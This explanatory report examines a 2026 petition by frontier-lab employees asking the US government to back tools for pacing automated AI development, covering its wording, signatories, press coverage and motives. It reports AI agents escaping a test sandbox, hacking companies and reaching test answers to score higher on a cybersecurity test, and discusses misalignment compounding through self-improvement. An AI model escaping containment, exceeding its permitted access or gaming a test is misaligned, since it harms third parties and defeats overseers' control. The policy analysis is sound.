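# Employee petitions at frontier AI labs asking governments to pace AI development: precedents and effects

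## What does it mean for AI lab staff to ask governments to pace AI?

Employees of AI companies have petitioned their employers for years, mostly over particular contracts and products. In 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies instead petitioned the US government about the pace of AI development as a whole. The statement they signed, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July (the July 2026 statement), asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

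Most of the signatories work at frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. There is no natural cutoff for what counts as "frontier", but California set a legal one in a 2025 law, SB 53. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations and, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*, puts extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

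What worries the signatories most is automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a company report from June 2026, has a small example. With each new release, Anthropic gives its model Claude a program that trains a little AI model, and asks Claude to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025 Claude managed roughly a threefold speed-up. By April 2026 it managed about 52-fold, where a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. (The multiple depends on how much slack the starting program leaves, so it does not mean that Anthropic trains its real models 52 times faster.)

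Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each generation of AI helps to build a more capable next one. Anthropic reserves the term for AI that builds its successor without human help, and said in June 2026 that it had not reached that point and might never. Some critics doubted that it was close, as Scientific American reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. One objection is that people still choose which problems to work on, and that this choice is what matters. Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from trying things, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude already does this work well.

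Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies. They did it to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, whereas OpenAI wanted the test to measure their skill. Anthropic is concerned that the rare misalignment in today's models could be passed on and compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them.

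### Four requests that sound alike

People who want governments to act on these dangers might want them to regulate AI, pace it, pause it, or build the means to pace it later.

Regulation sets rules for how companies build or release AI, but those rules need not limit how fast they develop it. For example, a lab could double its rate of progress and still comply with SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days (24 hours if people are in imminent danger) and may not retaliate against staff who report catastrophic risks.

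Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast AI capabilities advance across the field, which may mean slowing without stopping. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes several ways to do this. One is to make companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Another is to let companies use only models that are at least nine months old for AI research. The most ambitious is a ceiling on risk, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an actual slowdown. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, and that progress would still seem fast.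 Three months earlier, he had asked for regulation, in a legislative proposal on model testing.

A pause is a temporary halt to some or all frontier AI development. In its 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute demanded an "immediate pause for at least 6 months" on training the most powerful systems. The LessWrong post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* contrasts this demand with a coordinated slowing. Senator Bernie Sanders demanded a pause from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August 2026.

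The July 2026 signatories asked for a pacing mechanism, the technical and legal means by which several companies or countries could slow together and check that the others are doing so. Anthropic lists the parts that are missing: a way to verify that other developers have really slowed, an agreed trigger, an agreed condition for resuming, and somebody to adjudicate. Verification is difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. A person can support building this mechanism without thinking it should be used yet.

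In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an analogy from Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. Eth compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car, at least until someone can turn the engine off. In this analogy, the July 2026 signatories were asking for help designing the off switch.

News coverage blurred these requests almost immediately. Washenko (2026) named the wrong request in the headline *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, and Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down the AI race* (2026) described a request for tools as a request for a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, came closer by reporting that staff wanted help building a slowdown plan. In June, Fortune (2026) had described Anthropic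 as urging an industrywide pause, when the company had written that it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause". Sanders blurred the distinction more subtly by describing the labs' own scientists as calling for "a pause button", which is roughly fair, in a letter that told the labs to pause.

The categories overlap in practice. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies pace their work with very little preparation, and that preparation would mainly make the pacing cheaper and more effective. If so, the lack of tools is a weaker reason to delay domestic pacing than international pacing, where verification is the hard part. Some proposals also combine regulation with pacing. In November 2026 Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to the list in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second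 Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), they include audits and embedded evaluators (outside safety assessors who work inside a company with employee-like access), which are regulation, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which is pacing.

### Petitioning an employer and petitioning a government

In April 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. In 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter opposing military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). Letters like these go to managers who can grant the request themselves and who have to keep working with the people who signed.

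A government does not depend on the signatories' labour as directly as their employer does, and it usually has to pass a law, spend money or negotiate with other countries before anything changes. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) offers two theories of activism by AI researchers. The first, which fits appeals to employers fairly well, treats researchers as workers who bargain. Their bargaining power is the ability to harm the other side if it fails to agree, while avoiding or withstanding harm to themselves. The second, which fits appeals to governments fairly well, treats researchers as an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about cause and effect in their field and a common policy aim. Such a community persuades best when the issue is uncertain and prominent, its members can reach decision-makers, policy is at an early stage, and the experts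 are more united than their opponents.

A petition to an employer can draw on both kinds of power, but a petition to a government rests mostly on expertise. This makes unity more valuable and probably favours modest requests. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Mowshowitz, endorsed the July 2026 statement as probably close to the best possible for that level of consensus, though his own views are much darker than its wording conveys.

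Belfield also describes AI researchers as "veto players", people who must agree before a change can happen. Staff who refuse to build a weapon can block the project, at least for a while, but refusal does much less to create a new international institution, which needs other people to act.

A petition addressed to governments sometimes also has other audiences, such as the labs themselves. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July 2026 statement and added that he would like labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

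### Where staff influence comes from

Lab staff have scarce skills, and they can leave. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2019 that researchers should "vote with their feet" and that their scarcity gave them a lot of individual power. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers overall. The threat to leave also gives weight to complaints from people who stay.

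This leverage has limits. Few technology workers belong to unions, and Belfield expected the supply of trained people to grow, although demand might grow faster. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, sees specialised skills and mobility as a source of power, but notes that resistance among AI workers seems to have lessened in recent years. Automation could weaken workers' leverage further. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and resignations do less harm to a lab that needs fewer engineers. Automation could also strengthen their leverage for a time, since each remaining engineer directs far more work and may be harder to replace. Either way, staff who expect full automation have a reason to use their leverage early.

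Staff also have influence because of their inside knowledge. Anthropic points out that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, because the companies hold the evidence. Staff see unreleased models and internal incidents months before outsiders do, if outsiders see them at all. Non-disclosure agreements are common and prevent staff from publishing much of what they know. Signing a petition partly gets around this by letting them share their conclusions without the confidential evidence, though readers then cannot check those conclusions. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer with three years' experience of evaluating AI capabilities, wrote beside his signature that the recent pace had shocked even him.

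The remaining source is credibility. People tend to believe a speaker who argues against their own apparent interest. Petty, Fleming and colleagues describe a consistent finding in persuasion research that audiences trust a speaker more, and see the message as more valid, when the speaker takes an unexpected position. For example, a politician who tells environmentalists what they do not want to hear gets credit for honesty. Lab staff seem to fit the pattern because a slowdown might well cost them money. Two weeks before the July 2026 statement, Guggenheim (2026) wrote in *AI's Economic Reckoning* that the employees of OpenAI and Anthropic included many soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires.

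Asking for a slowdown may not go against a lab's interests, because a slowdown that binds everyone also binds competitors and could protect whichever companies are ahead when it starts. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation has drawn accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, meaning the use of rules to serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. Signatures are even weaker evidence of what employees believe when executives sign too, as Amodei and several others did in July 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had helped to shape the petition's language. An employee who signs what the boss has signed takes little risk and may feel some pressure to join in. I would still give the executives' signatures some weight, because executives have a great deal of money at stake and can commit a company in a way that a junior engineer cannot.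 But their signatures are evidence about company policy more than about staff dissent.

### Telling whether a petition made a difference

Attribution means judging whether a petition caused a decision or whether the decision-maker would have made it anyway. It helps to define the petition's request beforehand. Signatories who asked for a pacing mechanism may welcome a transparency law passed after their petition, for example, but it is not what they asked for.

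- Did the decision follow the petition?
- Was it already under way?
- Did the decision-maker cite the petition?
- Is there a stronger rival cause?

A decision made before the petition cannot be its result, unless the decision-maker knew the petition was coming. If work had already begun, the petition can be credited only with changing its size, timing or content. A citation of the petition is useful but fairly weak evidence, because politicians like to quote experts who agree with them. A company's silence about the petition also proves little, since it may not want to admit that its staff forced it to act.

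Rival causes are the hardest part of judging a petition's effect, because one event can prompt both the petition and the decision. The July 2026 statement came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out. When Representative Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement on 4 August, his office's press release, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), cited both the employees' letter and the hacking incidents. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training.

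An invented case shows how the questions relate. In early July, 900 employees of a lab named Northlight petition their government to fund research on verifying AI training runs. In mid-August, an AI system shuts down a major port for two days. In October, the government opens a verification office with a $40 million budget. At the opening, the minister quotes the petition but talks for much longer about the port shutdown.

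The employees claim a victory because the decision followed their petition and the minister cited it. But a draft budget from May already included $25 million for the same office, so the petition cannot explain why the office exists and explains at most the other $15 million. The date of the increase matters more than what the minister said. If the finance ministry approved the extra money in late July, before the port closed, the petition is the better explanation. If it approved the money in September, the port closure is also a strong explanation, and the employees can fairly claim only that they may have helped.

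## What did the July 2026 statement say, and who signed it?

The July 2026 statement is about 160 words long, and its only request is in the last sentence. In the earlier sentences, the signatories explain why they think the request is necessary, and they hedge almost every claim.

### The text

The signatories begin with the hope that AI could create "a dramatically better future", but they do not think this is certain. Their premise is that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". An employee who doubts that automation is near could still sign, since the premise is only about what the companies believe. The signatories admit that they cannot predict how much automation would speed up progress, but they see "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outpace people's ability to understand or control them.

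Evidence on the premise was mixed that summer. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed the statement, reported it in issue 467 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. In the same issue, he described an experiment in which researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors graded the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both. Claude handled the engineering, but it settled on narrow lines of research too early and contributed nothing new. Clark also reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, although people had chosen the problems. Two papers are a very small sample, and models have improved a lot since, so the rejections are weak evidence against a premise worded only as "could be close".

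The signatories also write that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" so that they can deal with new dangers, improve security and supervise AI better. This wording doesn't commit anyone to using the option, so it leaves room for a lot of doubt. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed anyway because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

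The signatories see competition as the obstacle to buying time. They say each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* treats this as an admission that nobody will slow down unilaterally. That goes a little further than the statement does, since companies can resist pressure.

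The signatories also write that the world lacks the tools to pace "frontier-wide progress". "Frontier-wide" matters because any lab can already slow its own work.

The statement introduces its request by tying it to "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". Over the previous two months, the Trump administration had begun to restrict new models. Nolan reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for several weeks because of export controls and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reads the phrase as a way to pitch the new effort to the White House as a continuation of existing policy.

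The signatories ask the US government to "support an international effort" that would produce technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development at the frontier. Supporting the effort is a smaller commitment than leading it or paying for all of it. The signatories also leave open whether anyone should use the tools once they are developed, and they give no deadline, budget, responsible agency, list of countries or trigger for slowing down.

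Tim Fist, who works on technology policy, pointed out that the signatories also do not specify what form an intervention would take or offer evidence conclusive enough to persuade lawmakers. Mowshowitz agrees that both are missing but thinks including either would have been a serious mistake. He is probably right that details would have divided the signatories. Still, the omissions make it hard to tell when a government has done what the signatories asked, because almost any government programme on AI verification could pass for a partial answer.

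### How the request became a "slowdown" in the headlines

Nolan, The Decoder and The Next Web all explained that the signatories were not asking for a slowdown now, but people who read only headlines would often have thought they were.

The statement asked for tools to slow AI development, but Hadas Gold's CNN story opened by saying that top staff had urged the government to slow it so that safety measures could catch up. The story's second sentence described the request correctly. Local stations republished the story, including ABC7 Los Angeles, whose headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), repeated only the error. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* describes tools for slowing AI "if necessary", but its headline also omits that condition.

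Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) contains a different error. It correctly reports that the signatories wanted no immediate pause, but it credits them with several extra recommendations, such as government support for AI safety research, when the statement contains only one request.

The confusion is understandable, because some of the people involved did talk about slowing down. On the day of publication, Sam Altman said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" to survive. The Next Web explained that the letter was not a call to stop, but described Gao's remedy as the one on which "the whole letter turns".

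But Gao was speaking for himself, as the *Pacing the Frontier* website labels its comments as personal, and only 76 of the first 1,171 signatories left one. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". His account is compatible with Gao's comment if Gao is in a minority. That seems likely, though nobody appears to have polled the signatories.

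### How many people signed

Somebody saved a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatures: 867 with names and 267 anonymous. The count on the website then rose to 1,171, and by the next day to 1,224. Le360 gave a figure of 1,273 on 30 July, and Notebookcheck reported more than 1,290. The count had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Simon Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The highest figure is the "~1337" in Clark's newsletter. (In old hacker slang 1337 spells "elite", so Clark may have rounded towards a joke.)

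If Clark's figure is about right, roughly 85% of the signatories had signed by the end of the first day. The organisers had evidently collected most of the names before publication, and Bloomberg had reported that the letter was circulating. Publicity and the companies' endorsements added only about 200 more.

The 28 July copy also lists totals by employer. The last column of this table gives a separate estimate of how many of each company's staff signed.

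| Employer | Signatures on 28 July | Share of all signatures | Estimated share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47.0% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29.1% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 16.8% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5.5% | no estimate |
| Others | 18 | 1.6% | no estimate |

The staff estimates come from Andrew Trask, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes. On the evening of 28 July, Trask counted the signatures from each company by searching for its name on the website, then divided each count by the company's number of employees on LinkedIn. This gave 546 of 5,567 at Anthropic, 350 of 10,473 at OpenAI and 199 of 10,219 at Google DeepMind, or about 4% across the three.

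The staff totals are the weak part of these estimates. They rely on how people describe their own employment on LinkedIn, so they probably include some contractors and some former staff who never updated their profiles, and they omit employees who have no profile. The Google estimate has a more serious problem because Mowshowitz takes 10,219 to be the staff of Google DeepMind, but the signatories include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. DeepMind's own rate is therefore probably below 1.9%. Google as a whole employs far more than 10,219 people, so its rate is certainly far below 1.9%.

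Trask's numerators may also be slightly high, because a text search also finds company names in people's comments. This matters much less, since using the 533 signatures in the saved copy would lower Anthropic's share only from 9.8% to 9.6%.

The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Anthropic would need almost three times as many employees as LinkedIn shows to bring its rate down to OpenAI's. Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten employees had not signed by that evening. Some of them may have disagreed, but others may have been busy, cautious or unaware of the letter, so the figures are weak evidence of how many people opposed it.

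### Senior signatories and absences

The signatories include more senior leaders than the overall rate of 4% suggests. From Anthropic, Dario Amodei signed with four other co-founders: Clark, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. OpenAI's signatories included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google, also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Willison also names Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence.

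Many signers of *Pacing the Frontier* work on making models more capable, so the statement did not come only from the labs' safety teams. The signers include OpenAI's lead for pretraining systems (pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model) and the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic and a content producer at Meta also signed.

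Altman, Demis Hassabis and Mark Zuckerberg are not among the prominent signatories listed first on the site. Altman nevertheless supported the statement publicly. Hassabis had recently called for an international standards body for new AI models, a related idea that Altman endorsed. Zuckerberg, by contrast, was opposed. On the day his chief scientist's signature became public, he complained that the rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", and told the New York Times that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values", as The Next Web reported.

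It is unclear whether anyone from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed. On 29 July, Mowshowitz described xAI, by then part of SpaceX, as the only conspicuous absence. A day later, Le360 listed xAI among the signatories' employers, along with Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. Both could be right, since the statement gained 49 names between the two reports. However, Le360 also misreported the contents of the statement, so its list may be unreliable. Any signatories from xAI must be few, since only 18 signatures on the first day came from outside the four largest employers, and at least six of those were from Thinking Machines.

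A bigger gap is that none of the signatories' employers named by Clark or in news reports is Chinese. Clark wrote that the statement had senior support from all the major Western labs. The signatories want an international effort and write that countries as well as companies are under pressure to race, but the list is evidence only about what people in Western companies would accept.

### Who organised it, and who checked the names

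Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder. Le360 describes them as the statement's backers and says they want to make sure governments have the tools to manage future AI advances while innovation continues.

The people who ran the website also decided how some names appeared. An OpenAI employee who posts online as "roon" signed with a real name, but the organisers printed the pseudonym because they thought it would be "cooler", according to a post by roon that Mowshowitz quotes. So in at least this case, they knew who the signatory was.

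Le360 calls the signatories "verified" but does not describe how they were checked. Outsiders can look up many of the 867 named people. The 267 anonymous entries list only an employer, so the public has to trust the organisers about those. Anonymity protects people who fear consequences at work, but it makes false signatures harder to catch. Even if every anonymous entry were false, 867 names would remain, including all the senior signatories.

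"Employees" is also a slightly loose description of the signatories. One is listed as a consultant to Anthropic, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed as head of AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation.

### Whose petition was it?

OpenAI helped shape the statement's wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it almost immediately, whereas employees usually write such letters to say something their managers would prefer not to hear. According to Axios, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill on 29 July that he had also discussed the need for pacing directly with White House officials.

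The two endorsements differ a little. OpenAI said the need for pacing would come "at some point in the future", when AI might be accelerating so fast that the world has to respond. It hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, together with other labs and the open-source community. Anthropic said that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed, and linked the petition to its June report on recursive self-improvement. In a statement carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, it explicitly mentioned "the ability to slow" AI. Neither company promised in its endorsement to slow its own work.

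A letter published four days before the July 2026 statement gives some context for OpenAI's mention of the open-source community. In it, Microsoft and other companies defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison notes that OpenAI later signed the letter and Anthropic did not. The letter and the statement do not strictly contradict each other, because a government could limit how fast the strongest models improve without banning downloads. But they are in tension, since a company cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it.

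Google and Meta took no comparable position in the first days. Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google did not immediately respond.

OpenAI and Anthropic employees supplied 76% of the signatures on the first day, while Google and Meta employees supplied 22%. This fits the idea that company support led more employees to sign, but doesn't establish it. Employees' views could also have led the companies to support the statement, or both could have a common cause. Anthropic, for example, has long attracted people at every level who worry about AI risk, and they would be likely to sign regardless of what management did.

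Any pressure from management to sign cannot have been very strong. Almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, which would be strange if they were signing mainly to please their managers, and the large majority of staff at both endorsing companies felt free not to sign.

Employees signed the statement, but calling it an "employee petition" can mislead readers about who wanted it to succeed, because the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking Washington for the same thing. Signing was riskier at Meta, whose chief executive was publicly arguing for the opposite. The 62 signatures from Meta are therefore better evidence of independent staff opinion than a similar number from Anthropic would be.

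### Did the wording understate the danger?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, welcomed the statement as progress but thought it was far from candid. He assumed that the companies' communications teams had fought over every phrase. Mowshowitz reproduces Soares's criticism clause by clause and replies to most of it.

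Soares first objected that the statement understated the danger. Experts disagree, he wrote, about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, yet the signatories wrote only that a better future is not guaranteed. He argued that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would accept a joint statement from the engineers that began with the prospect of better commutes. Mowshowitz agreed that the sentence about a better future was the most softened in the text. Soares also disliked the words "to realize AI's potential", because they present AI as a good thing that needs some extra care. Mowshowitz found that criticism too harsh, although he would have preferred "potential upside".

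Soares complained that the phrase "emerging risks" seemed meant to carry two meanings. Ordinary readers would think of current problems, such as models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, while many signatories would have in mind future systems that hide their tracks, copy themselves, improve their own intelligence and eventually displace humanity. Mowshowitz conceded that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it because it lets people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks.

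Soares was equally unhappy with the remedies. He thought human security measures would be futile once recursive self-improvement was well under way, and he did not see how oversight would solve the problem. He also thought that listing these remedies made the danger look manageable by ordinary means. Mowshowitz answered that both remedies help somewhat, and that people can agree a measure is necessary before they argue about whether it is sufficient.

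Soares proposed saying instead that society may need the option to *stop* before automated AI research gets out of control. He argued that "may need" already protected the signatories, so they could follow it with a blunt verb. Mowshowitz said that he strongly agreed with this version and was sad not to see it, but that the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures. Soares called "pace" a weasel word, but Mowshowitz admired it because it separated the request from earlier campaigns for a pause or a shutdown. He thought the statement was about as explicit as it could be without losing important people.

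Nobody circulated the blunter version, so we can only guess how many people would have signed it. There is decent evidence that the word "stop" would have lost signatures. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who was proud to have signed, wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping", and Sawyer had doubts even about pacing. The evidence that a blunter description of the danger would have lost signatures is weaker. Gao wrote publicly about survival, and Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Both gave their names and employer. A statement that described the danger more bluntly but kept the modest request might have lost fewer signatures than a call to stop.

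## Why did employees sign?

Axios traces the growing demand for government action to three disclosures that Anthropic and OpenAI made about their own models between April and July 2026. The signatories' comments only partly support this. Hardly any mention a particular event, and some of the commenters had evidently been worried for much longer.

### The months before the statement

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes these skills to the model's general strength in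 coding and reasoning. If that is right, any lab that makes a model much better at coding may also make it much better at hacking.

Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available. It gave access to more than 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software first. It warned that other developers would soon have similar models, and that some might be less careful. By June the model had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, faster than people could patch them.

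In early May, Anthropic's Jack Clark estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Anthropic published its evidence for this trend on 4 June, in the report on recursive self-improvement. Claude's share of the company's new code had risen from the low single digits in early 2025 to more than 80%. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic cautioned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

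The report also quotes employees about this. One had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything worked, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters". Many of the people who signed in July were doing this kind of work, so they knew from experience that their jobs were changing.

Anthropic called for a verifiable way to slow or pause AI development and wrote that it expected to slow or pause its own work if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did too. According to Axios, no frontier lab had explicitly called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism before. Scientific American wrote that the proposal gave few specifics. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that Clark said the company wanted to "give people a sense of what's coming".

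The breakout that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July happened during a test of its models' hacking skills. The models broke into several companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and had the answers to the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had weakened the models' refusals for the test and left some other safeguards off.

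OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented. It found no sign that the models had any goal beyond solving the test, which is reassuring about their aims but less so about how far they would go. Nolan reported that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and told law enforcement days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. On 28 July, the day the statement came out, OpenAI added that its models had also got into accounts on four other services during the incident, and into a few more during other tests. By then it had shut down the prototype.

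Euronews presented the petition as a response to the breach. The breach may well have persuaded people to sign, but Anthropic had called for almost the same thing seven weeks earlier, before anyone outside OpenAI and Hugging Face could have known about it. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, guessed that many signatories felt a general unease with several causes, which fits the comments better than any single event does.

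### What the signatories wrote

The copy of *Pacing the Frontier* saved on 28 July includes 70 comments by signatories. The table shows this report's own classification of the reasons given in all 70. Many commenters gave more than one reason, so the rows add up to more than 70.

| Reason given | Comments |
|---|---|
| Companies or countries are racing each other, or need to act together | 39 |
| AI is advancing too fast for safety work or society to keep up | 30 |
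| AI could escape human control, enable mass harm or cause another catastrophe | 24 |
| The means to slow down should exist before anyone needs them | 16 |
| Companies, markets or a few powerful people should not decide alone | 10 |
| No specific reason | 5 |

Many of the comments are only a sentence or two long, and another reader could easily move four or five in or out of the larger rows. Even so, the commenters probably wrote more often about the race and the need for coordination than about what AI itself might do.

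Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, thought competition was making all the labs minimize their work on catastrophic risks. Swante Scholz, also at Google, worried that "my company is contributing" to the race. These commenters mostly assumed that no lab could slow down alone.

John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed for a more strategic reason: the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. Common knowledge requires people not only to agree, but to know that the others agree and that the others know it too. Engineers at rival labs may privately favour slowing down but assume that the other labs would never consider it. Jeff Klingner of Google made the same point about staff in China and the United States. By this reasoning, signing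 does some good even if the government ignores the petition.

The commenters who wrote about speed often described their own work. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint" every few months to prevent new risks. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, reported that the models do more of the work every month, including designing experiments. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz, used to wish that big training improvements were easier to find and now half wishes they were harder.

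Only about a dozen of the 70 commenters mentioned automated AI development, the subject of the statement. The others wrote about AI progress in general or about particular dangers such as cyberattacks. Some may have left out automation because the statement already covered it, but the comments suggest that its supporters had broader worries than it describes.

They also disagreed about how bad the situation was. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "an insane and suicidal thing to do" to build AI smarter than humans when nobody knows how to control it. Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Drake Thomas, in a statement outside the website, gave very rough odds of 40% for an outcome about as bad as human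 extinction and another 30% for a future that falls far short of what it could have been.

People with very different views on slowing AI development could sign the same statement because it asked only for preparation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that a change of pace "may be needed, but will be hard and needs prep". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought that having no plan for one "would be negligent". He said most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. By contrast, David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

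A smaller group worried about who would be in charge. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines objected that many slowdown proposals would put AI in the hands of a few people, but he signed because he thought a mechanism invented in a crisis would be worse. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he distrusts governments with technology this powerful. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic went well beyond the statement and asked for binding regulation now.

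Only one of the 70, Walker Smith of Meta, names the Hugging Face breach. Dawn Song, who leads AI research at Meta, mentions ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on, but not the breach. The saved copy does not date the comments, so some people may have written theirs before 21 July. Others may have wanted to avoid embarrassing OpenAI, whose staff were signing alongside them. At least one signatory, Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic, had made up his mind before any of the three disclosures. His comment is just a link to an essay he published in March about restraining AI development.

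The breach did matter to some signatories who wrote elsewhere. Mo Bavarian, a researcher at OpenAI, had once thought work on alignment was premature, but now considered it the most critical problem in his field. He said Anthropic's software flaws and the Hugging Face incident had made the moment more serious. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, wrote that "recent events" had shown alignment needed more resources than staff had thought.

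The commenters were self-selected and made up only 6% of the people on the saved list, so they may not represent the other signatories. About 23% of Meta's signatories left a comment, compared with 4% of Anthropic's, so the table gives Meta's staff far more weight than their share of the signatories justifies. Leaving out all of Meta's comments does not change the order of the rows. Only 2% of anonymous signatories commented, compared with 7% of those who gave their names, so the employees with most to fear from speaking are nearly absent. The commenters were also writing for the public and may have picked the reasons they thought would persuade it.

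### Is the alarm a form of advertising?

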